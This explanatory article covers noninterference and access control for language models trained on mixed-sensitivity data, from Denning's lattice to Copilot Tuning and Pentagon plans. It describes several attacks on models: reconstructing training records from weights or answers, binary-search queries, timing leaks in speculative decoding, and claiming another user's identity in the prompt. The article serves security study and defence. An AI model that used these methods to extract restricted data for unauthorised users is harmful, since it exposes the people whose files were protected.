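# Noninterference guarantees for models trained or fine-tuned on mixed-sensitivity data

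## What is noninterference, and why does mixed training data raise the question?

Noninterference is a security property that a computer system has when nothing an uncleared person can observe depends on the secret data inside it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for military and government computers that held documents of several classifications and served people with different clearances. They later applied it to individual programs. A system fails the standard if an uncleared person can work out even one bit of a secret, for example from a changed total or an odd error message.

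Suppose an organisation trains a language model on all its documents, including those that only some staff may read, and then lets all staff query it. It is no longer obvious what any given person could learn from the model, or whether noninterference could hold at all.

### Labels, clearances and the lattice

Suppose a company has public, engineering and personnel files. Alice is an engineer, Bob works in human resources, and Charlie is an outside contractor.

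| User | Public | Engineering | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | no |
| Bob | yes | no | yes |
| Charlie | yes | no | no |

A security label is a mark on a piece of data that specifies who may learn it, and a clearance is the matching mark on a user. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave labels the mathematical structure they still have. In the company's case, a label can be the set of restricted categories that a document draws on. Public files have the empty set, engineering files have {engineering}, and personnel files have {personnel}. Information may flow from one label to another only if the second set includes everything in the first. Any two labels also have a combined label, which here is the union of the two sets. A memo that contains both a design schedule and the salaries of the engineers working on it gets the label {engineering,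 personnel}, and none of the three users may read it.

Denning derived these rules from consistency. If the company permits copying from file a to file b, and from b to c, then a ban on copying from a to c achieves nothing, because the data can reach c through b. Permission to flow must therefore carry through a chain. Similarly, if engineering data and personnel data may each flow into some file, then so may a mixture of the two, which makes the combined label the lowest one above both. A finite set of labels with such an ordering, such a combining rule and a lowest label forms a lattice. The levels from unclassified to top secret form a simple lattice in which, of any two levels, one outranks the other. The company's lattice is different because neither engineering nor personnel outranks the other.

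For a single observer, data is either high, meaning the observer may not see it, or low, meaning the observer may see it. The labels depend on the observer. Engineering files, for example, are high for Charlie and low for Alice.

### Two rules about reading and writing

D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a US research contractor, made the best-known early attempt to turn labels into rules for a machine. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out a general model of a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise", and they refined the model in several later reports. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restated the finished version in simpler notation. The model has two main rules.

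The simple security property, usually shortened to "no read up", lets a user read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. The rule controls access as a guard at a filing cabinet would, which is nearly enough to protect paper files.

The rule against reading up isn't enough for computers, because programs act on a user's behalf. Bob might run a program that quietly copies salaries from a personnel file into a public folder. Bob is cleared to read the salaries and Charlie is cleared to read the public folder, so Charlie can now get the salaries even though nobody has read up. The second rule, the star-property or "no write down", blocks this by forbidding a user, or a program running for that user, to alter anything classified below the user's current working level. Bell (1974), in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, allowed exceptions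 for trusted subjects, but only after someone had demonstrated that the subject would not commit the kind of compromise the rule exists to stop.

Both rules govern reading and writing. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged this in a passage that Rushby quotes, describing their aim as "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". But information can travel without anyone opening a container. If Charlie's screen shows a "disk full" warning only on days when Bob has saved a large personnel file, Charlie learns something about Bob's work from a message that no one thought to classify.

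### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what each user sees rather than by which files a user opens. It models a system as an abstract machine. Users issue commands, each command changes the machine's state, and the state determines the output each user gets. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

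To make this exact, let $w$ be any sequence of commands from all users, let $w_u$ be the output that user $u$ sees after it, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ struck out. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every possible $w$,

$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u$$

If Bob is in $G$ and Charlie is $u$, the condition requires that whatever Bob does, Charlie's screen looks exactly as it would have if Bob had not used the system. The "disk full" warning violates it.

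An equivalent way to write this compares two runs. If two command sequences become identical once Bob's commands are gone, Charlie must see the same thing after both. This two-run form is the one that carries over to ordinary programs, which start with some values in memory and finish with others. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the standard version. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two starting memories, let $C(\mu)$ be the memory that program $C$ leaves behind when it starts from $\mu$, and let $=_L$ mean "agree on every low variable". The program satisfies noninterference if, whenever both runs finish,

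$$\mu =_L \nu \;\Rightarrow\; C(\mu) =_L C(\nu)$$

In words: fix the low inputs, change the high inputs however you like, and the low outputs do not move.

This definition has two limits. The first is that it covers only the final values of variables, and an observer who times the program may learn more. Smith describes a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever its secret is, yet on one server it took twice as long when the secret was zero because of the way the data fitted into the processor's fast memory. The second is that it assumes a program without randomness. For a program that uses randomness, it is too weak to require only that the same set of low outputs stays possible. Smith takes an example from the computer scientist John McLean in which two program threads write to the same low variable in an order settled by a coin flip. One writes the secret, a number from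 1 to 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. Every value is possible whatever the secret is, but the true secret turns up with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200. An observer who guesses that the final value is the secret will therefore be right about half the time. Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by requiring that changing the high inputs not change the probabilities of the low outputs.

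### How a checker rejects a leak

A definition over all possible pairs of runs is not something a programmer can test by trying them. What made noninterference usable for programs was a way to check the text of the program before anyone runs it. Here is a program with two leaks, in which `salary` is high and `memo` and `band` are low:

```
memo := salary
if salary > 100000 then band := 1
else band := 0
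```

The first line is an explicit flow, a direct copy from high to low. The other two lines create an implicit flow. They only assign constants to `band`, but anyone who reads `band` afterwards knows whether the salary is above 100,000. Deleting the last line would not prevent this, because if `band` starts at 0 and stays at 0, the reader learns that the condition was false. Denning pointed out in 1976 that information flows through a condition even when the machine skips the command that depends on it.

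*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) turned Denning's analysis into a type system. Ordinary type systems stop a programmer from adding a number to a word. This one gives every variable a security level and accepts a program only if the levels satisfy a few rules, two of which matter here.

In an assignment, the value and the variable that receives it must have the same level. The checker may treat a low value as high, since upward flow is harmless, but it may not treat a high value as low. The first line assigns a high value to `memo`, which is low, so the checker rejects the line.

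In a conditional, the condition and the commands under it must have the same level. A command is high only if every variable it assigns to is high. Here the condition mentions `salary`, so it is high, but both commands assign to `band`, so they are low. The checker may raise a condition's level and lower a command's, but neither change makes these levels match, so it rejects the conditional too.

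Volpano and colleagues then proved that every program their rules accept satisfies noninterference for runs that finish. Their proof uses two lemmas that apply the earlier pair of rules to expressions and commands. An expression of a given level reads nothing above that level, and a command of a given level writes to nothing below it. However, the checker also rejects some programs that leak nothing. It uses only levels, so it would reject the conditional above even if both commands set `band` to 0.

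### Declassification

Strict noninterference forbids many things people want. The company may want to publish its average salary, which depends on every individual salary. A password prompt also violates noninterference, because each rejected guess rules out one possible password. Declassification is a deliberate decision to let information flow to people its label would exclude. Some programming languages let the programmer write this decision into the code as an explicit exception, which the checker accepts.

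Keeping the exception as small as its author intended is hard. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2007) classify proposed policies by what information they release, who releases it, where in the system and when. They warn that a policy that controls only one of these can be bypassed through the others. Their example is a rule that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can request different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number.

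### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training sets the weights. The training program shows the model a passage from the training data and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted it. For one token the loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $p$ was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and if $p$ was 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then works out the gradient, which tells it for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves all the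 weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Training repeats this step many times. A common summary of the result is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 on a document means that the model's uncertainty at each token is roughly that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Unusually low perplexity on a document can be a sign that the model saw it in training.

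Developers generally train models in stages. Pretraining on a huge, general body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as a company's own files. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. Another method, which uses fewer computing resources, freezes the base model and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, so the new data affects only the adapter.

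### One assistant for Alice, Bob and Charlie

Suppose the company now builds an assistant by fine-tuning all the weights of a base model on the public, engineering and personnel files together, and gives Alice, Bob and Charlie the same chat window. The file server still enforces every label, and Charlie has not been given a personnel file, but the personnel files helped to set the weights that compute Charlie's answers.

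A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows why this differs from the three-line program. Each training record is a number $x$, and the loss is $(w-x)^2$, so the gradient is $2(w-x)$. The public record is 2, the personnel record is 10, the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. In the first step, the training program adds the two gradients, $-4$ and $-20$, and the weight moves to 2.4. Without the personnel record, it would have moved to 0.4.

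The program then takes a second step using only the public record. The weight is 2.4, which is above 2, so the step lowers it to 2.32. Without the personnel record, the same public record would have raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.72. So the personnel data used earlier changes the result of a step that uses only public data, even though the files are kept in separate batches.

In the three-line program, `salary` and `memo` were separate variables, so the checker could give each its own level and track the flow between them. Two training steps produce a single number, 2.32, and no part of it can be labeled public. A real model has billions of such numbers and a far more complicated loss, but ordinary training updates them in the same way, adding each record's contribution to the value left by earlier records.

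## What would noninterference mean for a trained model?

The three-line salary program had a starting memory and a final memory, so it was clear which values to compare. For a model, someone has to decide what counts as the input and the output. The usual choice is to treat everything between the company's files and Charlie's chat window as one program, with the training data as its input and whatever Charlie sees as its output. Noninterference then requires that changing the engineering and personnel files never changes what Charlie sees.

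### Two definitions

Two groups of researchers made this idea exact at about the same time. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, start from individual documents. They write $\ell(d)$ for the set of users who may read document $d$. In the company, a public file has the label {Alice, Bob, Charlie}, an engineering file has {Alice} and a personnel file has {Bob}. These labels list people rather than categories, so a longer list means a less restricted document. For a set of users $U$, the projection $D_U$ is the part of the dataset $D$ that every member of $U$ may read:

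$$D_U = \{d \in D : U \subseteq \ell(d)\}$$

Alice's projection contains the public and engineering files. The joint projection for Alice and Bob contains only the public files, because neither may read the other's restricted ones. The joint projection applies when they write a document together and both see the assistant's suggestions.

A machine learning component $f$ takes a query $x$, a dataset $D$ and a set of users $U$. Training involves chance, so $f(x, D, U)$ is a probability distribution over answers. The component satisfies noninterference if, for every $U$, every query $x$, every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible answers,

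$$D_U = D'_U \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[f(x,D,U) \in S] = \Pr[f(x,D',U) \in S]$$

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, sort the documents into security domains $d_1, \dots, d_m$ first, where a domain is a set of training records that share one label. User $i$ has an access policy $a_i$, which lists the domains that user may draw on. If public is domain 1, engineering 2 and personnel 3, then Alice has {1, 2}, Bob has {1, 3} and Charlie has {1}. The relation $D =_{a_i} D'$ means that two datasets agree on every domain in $a_i$. In slightly simplified notation, let $\mathcal{M}_D(a_i, x)$ be the distribution over answers that a model trained on $D$ gives to query $x$ under policy $a_i$. Noninterference for that policy requires, for every query $x$ and every $D$ and $D'$,

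$$D =_{a_i} D' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{M}_D(a_i, x) = \mathcal{M}_{D'}(a_i, x)$$

To apply both definitions, let $D$ be the company's real files and $D'$ the same files with every salary doubled. Charlie asks what a senior engineer earns. The public files are identical in $D$ and $D'$, so both definitions require every possible answer to have the same probability for either dataset. It would be a violation even if the assistant only became more likely to describe the pay as "generous" after the doubling. The answers Bob gets may change, because he is allowed to read the personnel files.

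For a single user, the two definitions classify the same data as low, but they label it differently. The memo that mixes a design schedule with salaries has an empty label in the first scheme, because none of the three users may read it, and needs a separate fourth domain in the second. Tiwari and colleagues also propose a relaxed version in which the probabilities may differ by a bounded factor.

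Wutschitz and colleagues use a convenient test for their definition, which is whether

$$f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U)$$

The right-hand side is the counterfactual model's answer, which is the answer the same procedure would give if it had never received the restricted documents. The test is sufficient for noninterference because, if $D_U = D'_U$, then $f(x,D,U)$ and $f(x,D',U)$ both equal that answer. It is also necessary because $D$ and $D_U$ have the same projection onto $U$, so noninterference requires their answers to match.

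### Why the system has to know who is asking

Both definitions give the system the user's permissions along with the query, as $U$ or $a_i$. Suppose the company leaves out the permissions and serves everyone from a joint model that answers a given question the same way whoever asks it. If the model satisfies noninterference for Alice, changing the personnel files can't change her answers, or Bob's, since he gets the same ones. By the same argument, if it satisfies noninterference for Bob, the engineering files can't affect anyone's answers. Only the public files can then affect the answers, so the company gained nothing by training on the rest.

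Restricted data is therefore useful only if the system gives different people different answers. The permissions must also come from a source Charlie can't tamper with. Wutschitz and colleagues assume that users must authenticate. A system that accepted "I am Alice" in the prompt as proof of identity would give Charlie the engineering files if he typed it, even though the system met the formula for each policy.

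### A property of pairs of runs

Some security rules, such as ordinary access control, apply to each run of a system separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a complete record of a run, which they call a trace, can check whether that run broke the rule. Noninterference can't be checked from a single trace, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another run with different high inputs. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty.

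The definition compares two runs, so one way to verify a deterministic program is to join it to a copy of itself with every variable renamed, start both with equal low values, and prove that the low values still match at the end. For a model, each run includes collecting the data, training and answering.

Suppose training in the one-weight toy model now continues until the total loss over all the records is as low as possible. The gradients $2(w-x)$ then add up to zero, so $w$ is the mean of the records. Training on the low records 2 and 4 gives $w = 3$.

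Suppose an auditor receives only the finished weight, 3. It might be the mean of 2 and 4 alone, or of 2, 4 and a high record that happened to be 3. In the second case the procedure violates noninterference, because a high record of 9 would have produced a weight of 5. Noninterference is therefore not a property of a single set of weights, and the auditor needs to know how the company trained the model and how it turns weights into answers.

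Studying only the answering stage doesn't work either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a noninterference theorem for records that a policy excludes from a decision interface, but it expressly offers no end-to-end confidentiality theorem for a trained model. As the paper notes, encrypting source records does not make a model private if the model learned from the unencrypted text. Similarly, blocking an interface from opening personnel files does not make the model behind it private if the model has already trained on them.

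### When the user holds the weights

The strictness of noninterference depends heavily on what the user can observe. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) separates black-box access, where an attacker can only send queries and see results, from white-box access, where the attacker also has the weights and internal activations. Its white-box attacker has the training set too, which would be pointless to assume here because the aim is to keep part of that set secret. Its intermediate, gray-box attacker can query the model and knows some of the training data. A low user of the company's assistant has at least that much access, because they may read the low data.

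Suppose first that Charlie gets the weights, perhaps because the company publishes them or installs the model on Charlie's laptop. Let $L$ be the low data, $H$ the high data and $A(L,H)$ the weights that training produces, which may be random. Noninterference holds exactly when, for every $L$, the probability distribution of $A(L,H)$ does not depend on $H$.

The proof uses the fact that someone who holds the weights can run any calculation on them. Suppose the distribution does depend on the high data. Then for some $L$ there are two versions of the high data, $H$ and $H'$, and a set $S$ of possible weights, such that

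$$\Pr[A(L,H) \in S] \neq \Pr[A(L,H') \in S]$$

Charlie can write a program that prints 1 if the weights are in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Even with the low data fixed, the probability that it prints 1 changes with the high data, so noninterference fails.

Conversely, suppose the weights have the same distribution for every $H$. Let $g$ be any calculation Charlie might run on them and $T$ any set of results. The result lands in $T$ exactly when the weights are among those that $g$ maps into $T$, and the probability of that doesn't depend on $H$. So Charlie can't learn anything about the high data from any calculation on the weights.

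This condition is strict because one possible value of $H$ is no high data at all, so the weights must have the same distribution as those of the counterfactual model. The model therefore cannot have learned anything from the personnel files. Adding some noise to the weights doesn't satisfy the condition. If the company adds a random number centred on zero to the toy weight, the result still tends to fall near 5 with the high record and near 3 without it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives a corresponding practical rule that a company may provide a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user is allowed to read every document in the fine-tuning set.

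### Recovering a record from an average

In the toy model the leak is total. Let the low records be 2 and 4 again and let the one high record be 9. The mean is $(2+4+9)/3 = 5$. A user who knows the low records and knows that there are three records in all computes

$$3 \times 5 - 2 - 4 = 9$$

and has the high record exactly. Without the count, the user can't be sure. A weight of 5 would also result from two high records that add up to 14. But the user still learns that the weight is 5 and not 3, which already violates noninterference.

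The calculation uses the fact that the gradients of all the records add up to zero at the minimum, which is not specific to averages. At a weight of 5, the gradients of the low records are $2(5-2) = 6$ and $2(5-4) = 2$. The missing record's gradient must therefore be $-8$, and solving $2(5-h) = -8$ gives $h = 9$. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a family of standard statistical models that includes linear and logistic regression. It proves that someone who has the fitted weights and every training record but one can solve for the last record exactly, provided that training reached the true minimum and the model includes a constant term. This holds whether the model overfitted its data or generalised well.

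Balle and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every training record except the target. They call this attacker unrealistic, but chose it partly because a defence that works against it will also work against weaker ones. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) drops the assumption. It studies convex problems, whose loss is bowl-shaped as in the toy model, and learning procedures that do nearly as well as possible on new data from any distribution. For any such procedure, an efficient attack can recover a fixed fraction of the training set. This is a worst-case result, because the attacker designs the distribution that the data comes from.

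The weights of a large language model reveal information about its training data, even though its loss isn't convex and no one can invert its training with simple algebra. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used published weights to select documents from a large text collection, and a model trained on those documents performed close to the original. The method finds data similar to the training data, which may or may not include the actual training documents, but noninterference forbids that kind of leak too.

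### When the user sees only answers

If Charlie sees only answers, the weights may depend on the high data as long as Charlie's answers do not. Suppose the toy system keeps two weights, 3 for the mean of the low records and 9 for the mean of the high ones. It can answer Charlie using only the 3 without violating noninterference, although publishing both weights would violate it. Tiwari and colleagues propose a design that works this way, with a separate small module for each domain.

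Restricting Charlie to answers gives much less protection when the model is a single averaged weight. Suppose the system returns only whether $w$ is above a number that Charlie chooses. Charlie asks about 4, and the answer is yes. Since $w$ is the average of three records, $2 + 4 + h > 12$, so $h$ is above 6. The weight itself would reveal more, but Charlie can ask again with a different number. If $h$ is a whole number from 0 to 100, seven well-chosen questions identify it, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. This is why both definitions cover every query, not only those users are likely to send.

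In experiments on larger models too, taking away the weights made attacks harder but did not stop them. Balle and colleagues tried to reconstruct a missing training image from an image classifier. They trained thousands of similar classifiers, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, and then trained a second network to work backwards from a classifier to the image. With the weights, the average squared error per pixel was 0.0089 on handwritten digits and 0.0049 on small colour photographs. With only the classifier's output scores, it rose to 0.0110 and 0.0198. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was closer to the target than the nearest image the attacker already had, which meant an error below 0.0232 for digits and 0.0291 for photographs. By this measure, the attack succeeded on average both with and without the weights. *TRACE* (2026), an attack that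 reconstructs text by comparing a language model before and after an attempt to make it forget that text, also works less well from output probabilities than from weights, but it still recovers some of the text.

A guarantee that covers only the model's answers also holds only while Charlie can't access the weights. Balle and colleagues warn that people can reverse-engineer models shipped inside products. If the company relies on this guarantee, it has to protect the weights file from Charlie as carefully as it protects the personnel files.

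### Randomness and seeds

Training a language model often starts from random weights and processes the records in random order, and the finished model picks its tokens at random. A computer generates these random choices from a number called a seed, so the same seed reproduces the same choices.

Wutschitz and colleagues attribute the randomness of $f$ to training. Tiwari and colleagues treat a model's answer as a distribution but don't mention randomness in training. Taken literally, their condition could fail even for two runs on identical data, because different seeds can produce different models. A definition can avoid this by averaging over seeds or by comparing runs that share a seed, but the two approaches give different guarantees.

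Let $h$ be a secret bit and let $r$ be a random bit from the seed. Training stores one weight, which is 0 if $h$ and $r$ are equal and 1 if they differ. Averaged over $r$, the weight is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $h$ is, so publishing the weight alone would reveal nothing about $h$. But anyone who has the weight and knows $r$ can work out $h$. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* discusses an older example of the same trick, in which a high user sees the random bit in advance and chooses an input so that the low user's screen shows the bit the high user wants to send. That system satisfies a standard extension of noninterference to systems with more than one possible behaviour.

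Seeds are not always secret. Balle and colleagues note that a developer may leave a fixed seed in public code, and that anyone who fine-tunes a public model starts from weights the attacker can download. In their experiments, the attack failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights, with the error on handwritten digits rising from 0.0089 to 0.0695. The company's assistant started from a base model, so if that model is public, Charlie can get the starting weights.

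Averaging over seeds can hide a leak that takes two questions to find. Suppose the model stores $r$ in one weight and whether $h$ equals $r$ in another, and answers one question from each. Each answer alone is a fair coin flip, but together they reveal $h$. Charlie can ask both questions because the company trains once and answers everyone from the same weights. This system would satisfy a definition that averages over training and checks one query at a time, but not the probabilistic noninterference in Clarkson and Schneider, which requires every complete sequence of low events to have the same probability whatever the high inputs are. For a chat assistant, that means comparing whole conversations, including several conversations with the same model.

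Requiring a match for each seed separately is stricter still and rules out both of these examples. It is safer when Charlie might learn the seed, but it also forbids some harmless effects. For instance, removing the personnel files could change the order in which the model trains on the public files, and so change its exact answers, even if the answers averaged over all seeds stayed the same.

### Stopping and timing

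Clarkson and Schneider call noninterference termination-insensitive when it compares only finished runs, because it then allows a program to stop for one secret and run forever for another. Termination-sensitive noninterference forbids this. Tiwari and colleagues state that their definition is termination-sensitive, so the restricted data may not influence when an answer ends. An assistant that gave Charlie short answers when salaries were low and long ones when they were high would violate this definition, even if every sentence were harmless.

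Neither formula includes how quickly the words arrive, which can also leak information. Many services use speculative decoding to answer faster without affecting accuracy. A fast method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one step. In one variant the guesses come from a stored collection of text, so when several tokens arrive at once, the user learns that the phrase is in the collection. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, chose prompts to exploit this and extracted the contents of such a collection at more than 25 tokens per second.

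If that collection held personnel files, the words on Charlie's screen could be exactly those of a model that had never seen them, so the system could satisfy a definition that compared only the words and still leak through timing. To rule this out, the definition has to count each token's arrival time as part of the output. The system then has to keep those times independent of the high data as well, which may mean giving up some of the speed.

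## What label should a model trained on mixed data carry?

When training ends, the company has to decide who may use the weights. Every other file on its server has a label. One way to find the right label for the weights is to treat training as a program and follow the labels through it, as the type system did with the salary program.

### One gradient step

Each training step computes new weights from the old ones and a batch of records. Suppose the base model is public and the first batch contains only public files. The new weights are then public too. The next batch includes one personnel file. The program computes the gradient from the whole batch, so the gradient gets the label {personnel}, and so does every weight it changes.

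Training on more public files, however many, doesn't restore the public label, because each step starts from weights already labeled {personnel}, as in the toy model. Once a batch includes an engineering file, the label rises to {engineering, personnel} and stays there.

The type system of Volpano and colleagues gives each variable one fixed level but reaches the same result. If the programmer declares the weights public, the checker rejects the step that uses the personnel file. If the programmer declares them {engineering, personnel}, the checker accepts the training program but rejects any line that shows Charlie an answer computed from the weights.

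A weight needs the high label even if training on the personnel files did not change it. Some language models have a separate row of weights for each input token, and in the simplest form of training a row changes only when its token appears in the batch. Suppose the row for "severance" is the same after training as it was in the public base model. Anyone who compares the two learns that the word never appears in the personnel files. This is an implicit flow, like the one in the salary program when `band` stayed at 0.

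Decisions about training can also carry information. Developers often stop training when the loss on a held-out set of documents stops falling. If that set includes personnel files, those files help determine the number of training steps, so the weights take the files' label even though no gradient came from them.

The label then passes to everything computed from the weights, including answers, saved copies and any second model trained on those answers. This follows the high-water-mark rule, under which anything derived from several sources takes their combined, most restrictive label. An adapter limits the spread, because only the adapter and the answers that use it are labeled high.

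### Safe but coarse

The high-water-mark rule makes noninterference easy to prove. If a user is cleared for everything in the training set, then none of the training data is high for that user, so no answer can reveal high data. Everyone else gets no answers. The argument holds even if cleared users have the weights. It depends only on the training files being labeled correctly, not on how models learn or what attackers can do.

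The drawback is that the label shows only that information might have flowed, not how much. Suppose the toy model's weight is the mean of 999,999 public records, each equal to 2, and one personnel record equal to 10. The weight is 2.000008, but it gets the same label as a weight that copies the personnel record exactly.

The difference can even be zero. If the company rounds the weight to three decimal places, it stores 2.000 for any personnel record between 0 and 100, given these public records. The label is still {personnel}. This conservative label is justified because other public records could put the mean right at a rounding boundary, where the personnel record would determine the stored value. Measuring how much anyone can recover from a real model's weights takes experiments, and the label doesn't depend on their results.

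The rule also greatly restricts who may use the model. If each document's label lists the users who may read it, the model's label keeps only the users who appear on every list. No one at the company may read both the engineering and the personnel files, so no one may use the assistant trained on them.

This can happen even when most people may read most things. If there are 1,000 employees and 1,000 training documents, and each employee has a 99% chance of being allowed to read any given document, independently of the others, then the chance that a particular employee may read all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The expected number of employees who could use the model is about 0.04. Real permissions are not independent, because people on the same team can usually read the same files, so a less wasteful choice of documents is possible.

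### Choosing documents and users together

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) accept the strict rule and look for training sets that leave somebody able to use the model. They draw the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users or groups of users on the other, and an edge wherever someone may read a document. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of users in which every user is connected to every document. The company can safely train a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the users in that biclique.

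Take three users, A, B and C, and four documents:

| Document | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | yes | yes | yes |
| d2 | yes | yes | no |
| d3 | yes | no | yes |
| d4 | yes | yes | no |

Training on all four documents would produce a model that only A may use. Serving all three users would leave only d1 to train on. The size of a biclique in edges is the number of users times the number of documents, which gives a way to compare these options with the ones in between:

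| Users | Documents they can all read | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | d1 | 3 |
| A | d1, d2, d3, d4 | 4 |
| A, C | d1, d3 | 4 |
| A, B | d1, d2, d4 | 6 |

No other choice beats six, so the company would train on d1, d2 and d4 and give the model to A and B.

If an administrator already knows who should use the model, they need only go through the documents once and keep those that all the chosen users can read. Finding the largest biclique without that information is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, they collect every document that everyone on the list can read, then add any other user who can read all of those documents. They drop candidates with too few users or documents and keep the remaining one with the most edges.

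In the example, the distinct lists are {A, B, C}, {A, B} and {A, C}, so the shortcut finds the best answer without checking A alone. Suppose instead that one document is readable by A and B, another by A and C, and a third by A and D. Each list yields a biclique with two edges, but A alone can read all three documents, which gives a biclique with three edges that the shortcut misses. The shortcut is sure to find the maximum only if the best set of users is itself the access list of some document. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be common in large organisations, where a few access lists tend to cover many documents.

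However, the edge count is a crude measure of value. One user with six documents scores the same as six users with one document, and a cafeteria menu counts as much as a product design. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting users and documents by importance as a later extension.

### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, a commercial product, uses a version of this method. It lets an organisation adapt a language model to its own documents and build assistants on top of it. Whoever builds the model chooses the source files and the security groups that will use it. The system leaves out any file those groups can't read, and suggests other groups that would allow more files to be included.

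According to Microsoft's administrator guide, the system copies the selected content from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and trains on this snapshot. The snapshot keeps the permissions in force at the time of tuning. Later edits to a source file don't change the snapshot, and they affect the model only if the organisation retrains it. Retention and data loss prevention policies on the original files don't carry over to the snapshot either.

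Permission changes are harder to handle than edits. Suppose Bob's group can read every training file during tuning, but a week later Bob loses access to one of them. The file server immediately stops him from opening it. The model doesn't change, and according to Microsoft, the people and groups configured during tuning can use it until the owner updates the sharing settings. Unless Bob was also removed from one of those groups, he can apparently keep using a model trained on a file he may no longer read. He may learn little from this, since he could have read the file before, but if he never opened it, the model would still give him a way to get at its contents.

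The owner can change the sharing settings at any time, and Microsoft's guide doesn't specify whether the system then checks new users against the permissions in the snapshot. In the FAQ, Microsoft recommends treating each model as a copy of its training data, which is the high-water-mark rule. An administrator following this recommendation would need to review who can use the model whenever someone's access to the source files changes.

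Deletion is simpler because Microsoft doesn't try to remove one document's influence from the weights. An administrator can delete the whole agent, which also deletes its model and snapshot. Microsoft tells customers in its product overview that they must retrain if someone whose data went into the model makes a valid deletion request under European privacy law.

Bhatt and colleagues' proof covers a model at the moment of training, with the access lists as they stand at that time. They list permission changes and access lists that were wrong from the start as future work.

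### The Pentagon's plan

The same question arises in government, with higher stakes. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Defense was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models were already working with classified material, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that they read it only to answer questions. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights.

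Under the plan, a copy of the company's model would be trained in data centres accredited for classified work. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to test the approach first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

These precautions protect the data during training but don't settle who may use the finished model. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in MIT Technology Review that staff could get information above their clearance if the whole Defense Department shares one model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

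Training a separate model for each classification level would only partly solve this. In the US system, reading a secret file requires both a clearance and a work-related reason, known as a need to know. Two officers with the same clearance may therefore have access to quite different files, as Alice and Bob do, and a model trained on everything marked Secret would mix the files of both.

Later news has mostly been about which companies' models the department uses. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. In September, a senior official said that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). No one appears to have publicly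 confirmed that training on classified data has begun.

### Classified information in a new form

US law has long had rules for material derived from secrets. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, defines derivative classification as incorporating, paraphrasing or restating classified information, or generating it in new form. Anyone who does this must carry over the source's markings. An analyst who paraphrases a secret report in a briefing must therefore mark the briefing secret, even if the two share no sentences.

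The order is still in force. In a March 2026 notice on AI, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, confirmed that the order and its regulations apply to classified information on AI systems (ISOO, 2026). It also barred agency staff from entering such information into any system connected to an environment not accredited for it. The notice contains no rule for labelling a model's weights.

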